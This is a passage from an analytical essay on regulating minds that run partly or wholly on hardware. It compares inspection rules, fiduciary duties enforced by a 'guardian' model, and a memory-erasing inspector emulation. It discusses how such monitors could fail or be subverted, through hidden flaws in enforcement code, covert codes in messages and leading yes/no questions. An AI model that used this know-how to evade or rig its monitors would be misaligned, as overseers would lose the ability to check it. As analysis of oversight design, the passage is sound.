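A hazard rule would require oversight of any hardware that could copy a person or host another mind, whatever it is made of and whoever uses it. It broadens Bostrom and Shulman's proposal, which covers only hosting. An engineer could usually tell from the design alone whether the rule applies. It would exempt sealed neuron chips but cover a powerful implant that could run any program. Of the six rules, this one fits the reasons for oversight most closely.

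Applying this rule requires knowing how much hardware a mind needs. Bostrom and Shulman think that significant consciousness requires a lot of computation, but they note that many theories of consciousness, taken literally, imply that extremely simple systems could be conscious to some degree. On those theories, the rule might cover a pocket calculator. Even if Bostrom and Shulman are right, the rule covers the cloud-memory user's server. The server's capacity only makes a crime possible, which is a weak reason to read the user's plans.

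A suspicion rule would drop the boundary. An authority could inspect someone's thinking only if it had specific grounds for suspecting that individual, much as police usually need a warrant to search a phone. The rule would apply whether the thinking ran on neurons or chips, so nobody would have to measure how much ran on each. Ordinary humans would lose some protection, because a judge could in principle authorise the reading of a living brain. Legislators could forbid that separately, but the rules would then depend again on whether the thinking happened in a brain.

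The suspicion rule works less well for abuse hidden inside computers, because that abuse may never give anyone grounds for suspicion. Delay also matters more, since a fast digital mind could experience years of suffering while a judge considered a request.

### The rules compared

In the table, "open" means an authority could inspect the device, and "exempt" means it could not. The entries don't cover the rest of the person's brain.

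| Person | Body's surface | Integration | Control | Capability | Hazard | Suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone user (own notes and calendar) | Open | Exempt if the user relies on it as Otto does | Open if the maker can alter it remotely | Exempt | Probably exempt | Open only with grounds |
| Motor-implant user | Implant exempt, outside computer open | Exempt if two-way feedback is enough | Open if others run the decoder | Exempt | Probably exempt | Open only with grounds |
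| Mood-implant patient | Exempt | Probably exempt | Open, because doctors can adjust it | Exempt | Exempt | Open only with grounds |
| Cloud-memory user | Open | Partly exempt | Open | Open if recall is above the limit | Open | Open only with grounds |
| Half-replaced person | Exempt if the chips are in the skull | Exempt | Exempt if nobody else can alter the chips | Exempt | Exempt if the chips are sealed | Open only with grounds |
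| Neuron-graft user | Graft exempt, outside electronics open | Exempt if the graft joins the brain's circuits | Open if others control the electronics | Exempt | Exempt | Open only with grounds |
| Full emulation | Open | Exempt if the law counts it as a person | Open unless it controls its own hardware | Open if it is above the limit | Open | Open only with grounds |

A substrate line treats the half-replaced person worst, but all the other rules treat them well as long as the chips are sealed and inside the skull. Most of those other rules treat the cloud-memory user badly. The rules disagree most about the full emulation, and the body rule can treat two identical emulations differently. If surgeons replaced all of someone's neurons with chips, one at a time, the body rule would exempt that person while the chips stayed in their skull, but it would allow oversight of the same mind on a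 server.

### Protecting the person before the device

Some designs make it matter less where the line is drawn. Cassinadri proposes layered protection, which puts the biological person first, then devices that form part of the mind, and finally outside aids that only help it. The order matters when a device harms its user. Suppose a mood implant has become part of a patient's mind and begins to change her personality in ways she never agreed to. If the implant had the same standing as the rest of her, nobody could correct it without siding with one part of her mind against another. Under layered protection, the patient comes first because the device is protected only for her sake.

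Cassinadri's layers concern interference, but lawmakers could create similar layers for inspection. They might forbid reading a brain, require a warrant for the cloud-memory user's files, and allow routine checks of the server's other software. The user's files would then have more privacy than a company's database but less than a brain.

Layers work less well as more of the person becomes artificial. If the top layer covers only living tissue, the half-replaced person's new neurons get weaker protection, which is a milder version of drawing the line by substrate. If it covers anything that does a brain's work, officials need a test for integration. Cassinadri derives a device's moral standing from the organism attached to it. A full emulation has no biological person, so on this reasoning its hardware would have no one to derive standing from, even if the emulation thought and felt just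 as a human does.

### Oversight that rises by degrees

Oversight could also increase gradually with the artificial share of a person's thinking. For someone with a small implant, an authority would only certify the device. At higher shares it might examine logs, and near 100% it might monitor thoughts directly. A minor stroke that slightly raised the artificial share could then no longer move a patient from complete privacy to full inspection.

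But somebody would still have to measure the share. Suppose the law allowed one hour of inspection a year for each percentage point. The half-replaced person has artificial versions of about 9% of the brain's neurons, so they would face nine hours. If the law counted operations per second instead, the same person would face 34 hours if each chip performed five times as many operations as a neuron, and two hours if each performed a fifth as many. Under a 50% limit this person would be exempt on all three measures, and errors would matter only to people near the limit. On a sliding scale, errors would affect everyone with an implant, although each error would do less harm. Shorter inspections also may not protect privacy proportionally, since an inspector with only two hours might still find the one thing a person most wanted to hide.

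Bonagiri and colleagues would grade controls by what the software may do. One of their examples is Maya, a designer whose AI double drafts her emails and attends minor meetings for her. The double would need few controls if it only suggested replies, but it would need separate authorisation before it could accept contracts in her name. A log would record its permissions and any human approvals. This approach would suit the cloud-memory user fairly well, because nobody would have to compare the server with a brain.

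But software can also have power over people without acting. In the other main example, a clinic simulates how a patient named Diego would react to various treatments. The model takes no action, but Diego's therapist may come to trust its predictions over what Diego says. So Bonagiri and colleagues also want stricter rules whenever an institution uses such a model of someone. The logs help establish who was responsible for a decision, but they also reduce the user's privacy by giving a later inspector a detailed record of what the user delegated and when.

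### Duties for the operator

Bhattacharjee and colleagues would place the burden on whoever runs the device. They want companies that interpret brain signals to have duties similar to the fiduciary duties of doctors and lawyers, who must by law act in the interests of the people who depend on them. They also want engineers to build those duties into the AI models themselves. Users need this protection because they can't check how a model has interpreted their signals.

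A company has three duties to the user. The duty of loyalty forbids it to put profit or anyone else's interests above the user's, and requires it to disclose conflicts of interest. The duty of care requires thorough testing, continued monitoring and respect for the user's decisions. The duty of confidentiality requires the company to expose as little brain data as possible and share it only with informed consent. The safeguards could vary with the data, since a crude recording from the scalp may reveal very little.

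In the proposed design, one model decodes the signals and suggests an action, and a separate "guardian" model checks the suggestion against the duties before the system acts on it. For example, a paralysed person's brain may begin preparing to reach for an object before the person is aware of intending to. The guardian would let the system become more responsive, but wouldn't let a robotic arm move until the conscious intention appeared. It should also refuse to give advertisers the person's brain recordings. Monitoring would have to continue for as long as the person used the implant, because the decoding model may fill in missing signals as the sensors wear out, and may eventually invent intentions the user never had.

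Bhattacharjee and colleagues have drafted a legal clause that would make any business collecting neural data a fiduciary. It would cover companies that collect data from the motor-implant user or the mood-implant patient, but probably not the cloud-memory user's provider, because that user's files don't come from brain recordings. The proposal builds on the legal scholar Jack Balkin's broader idea of "information fiduciaries", which could cover that provider too. If the half-replaced person's chips were sealed and nobody operated them, nobody would have these duties, which seems right.

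The proposal's authors acknowledge several difficulties. It is hard to define a user's best interest without overriding what the user wants, so they suggest letting users overrule the model. Companies under financial pressure may weaken the safeguards, though having a separate trust hold the data could make this harder. They also worry that a model might leak private information when it meets an unfamiliar request, such as a demand from the police. The draft clause allows disclosure only for the user's benefit and with the user's consent, with no exception for warrants, so lawmakers would have to decide whether a court order overrides it.

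Fiduciary duties would protect users from operators much better than routinely inspecting users' thoughts would, but the duties could not reveal a victim whom a user was hiding.

### The inspector that forgets

Bostrom and Shulman's inspector, which discards its memories, is meant to find such victims without exposing anyone else's secrets. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) described an early version as a way for two hostile states to enforce a treaty on dangerous technology. Each state would supply copies of emulations it trusted. The copies would work in joint teams inside open-source software that protected them from tampering, and any member could alert the world to a violation. Their messages would be public, and short enough to prevent hidden codes. The teams would regularly revert to an earlier saved state, losing any secrets they had seen.

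Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, applies the idea to policing. Hanson uses the term "spur" for a copy that does one short task and then ends or retires. In the chapter *Rules*, an isolated police spur examines someone's private data in detail. If it finds no violation, it ends quietly, and outsiders learn only that it found none. Hanson also describes a "safe", which holds two copies and lets out only the answer to one yes-or-no question. Bostrom and Shulman add that the inspector's source code might be public, so that everyone could verify how it works.

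This would be far better than a human officer, who would remember everything. But a single bit can reveal a lot if the authority chooses the question. "Does this person intend to vote against the government?" also has a one-bit answer, and twenty such answers can distinguish about a million possibilities. The law would need to fix the questions in advance and limit how often anyone could ask them.

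Mistakes would also reveal secrets. A court could hardly convict someone on a bare "yes", so a positive result would presumably lead to a fuller search. In the earlier example, ten of 100,000 people with artificial cortex are hiding another mind. If the inspector wrongly flagged 1% of the others, investigators would search the thoughts of about 1,000 innocent people.

Publishing the code helps only if people can understand it. Bostrom and Shulman warn that when a program enforces a treaty, one side might hide a flaw in it that the other can't detect. One of their remedies is for the less expert side to design the program and the more expert side to check it. Similarly, civil liberties groups could write the inspector, and the government could decide whether to accept it.

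The inspector may also be a conscious mind, in which case routine inspection would create and delete enormous numbers of such minds. Hanson expects emulations to regard the end of a spur as something they choose not to remember, rather than as death. But Bostrom and Shulman caution that consent is not a reliable safeguard when an unusually compliant individual can copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. Shulman also saw a political danger, because a state could make one loyal copy for each of its other residents and use the copies to enforce a liberal constitution or to create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

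### Could it inspect a partly biological mind?

These proposals assume that the inspector can read everything relevant. That may be true of the cloud-memory user's server. In the half-replaced person, the inspector could read the artificial neurons if their makers had provided access, but it would see the living half only through the signals that passed between the two halves.

The authority would also need to know what those signals meant. T15's decoder learned from his own sentences, and an inspector would probably need a decoder trained on the thoughts of the person being inspected. That decoder could still be used to read the person's thoughts after the inspection, so the authority would have to delete it and its training data each time, then train a new one for the next inspection.

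Timing is another obstacle. An inspector can take as long as it needs with a computer, which can save its state and stop. But a living brain can't pause, so the inspector would have to keep up with the person's thinking or work from a copy of the artificial half. Copying people against their will is one of the abuses Bostrom and Shulman want inspectors to find. An inspector that ran the copy to learn what it was thinking might even create a second mind, then delete that mind along with the inspector's own memories.

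The inspector's connection to a mood implant would have to be read-only. The inspector would also miss anything that happened only in living tissue. An authority that was still suspicious after a clean result might ask to put electrodes in the rest of the brain.

### Is it an intrusion if nothing leaks?

If the inspector works perfectly, finds no crime and forgets everything, one could defend it by comparing it to a drug-sniffing dog. In *United States v. Place* (1983), the US Supreme Court decided that a trained dog's sniff of luggage was not a search, partly because it reveals only whether there are drugs inside. But unlike a dog, which can't read the letters in a suitcase, the inspector would understand everything it read, however briefly.

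Bostrom and Shulman think an AI could conceivably violate someone's privacy "merely by thinking", for instance by working out their inner thoughts from their public behaviour. If so, forgetting can't undo the violation, though it prevents further harm. They claim only that, with the inspector, no legitimately private information would leak to the outside world.

An authority could also avoid a person's devices by using records such as purchases and messages to build a model of the person's thinking without their knowledge. Bonagiri and colleagues call this a shadow twin. The authority could build one of the phone user as easily as of anyone with an implant. None of the six rules clearly forbids this, because the authority would be inspecting a model on its own computer.

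Cassinadri bases mental privacy on a person's control over information about themselves, so even a secret breach violates it. A secret breach may do no further damage, because people who don't know about it won't censor their own thoughts. People who know that others constantly oversee their thinking probably will censor it, and this can harm their autonomy and sense of identity. An inspector with public source code could hardly be a secret, so it would avoid this harm only if people trusted it. People who were sure that it looked only for captives might think as freely as before, but they would have good reason to be careful if their government could change the inspector's questions next year, even if the inspector erased its memory each evening.
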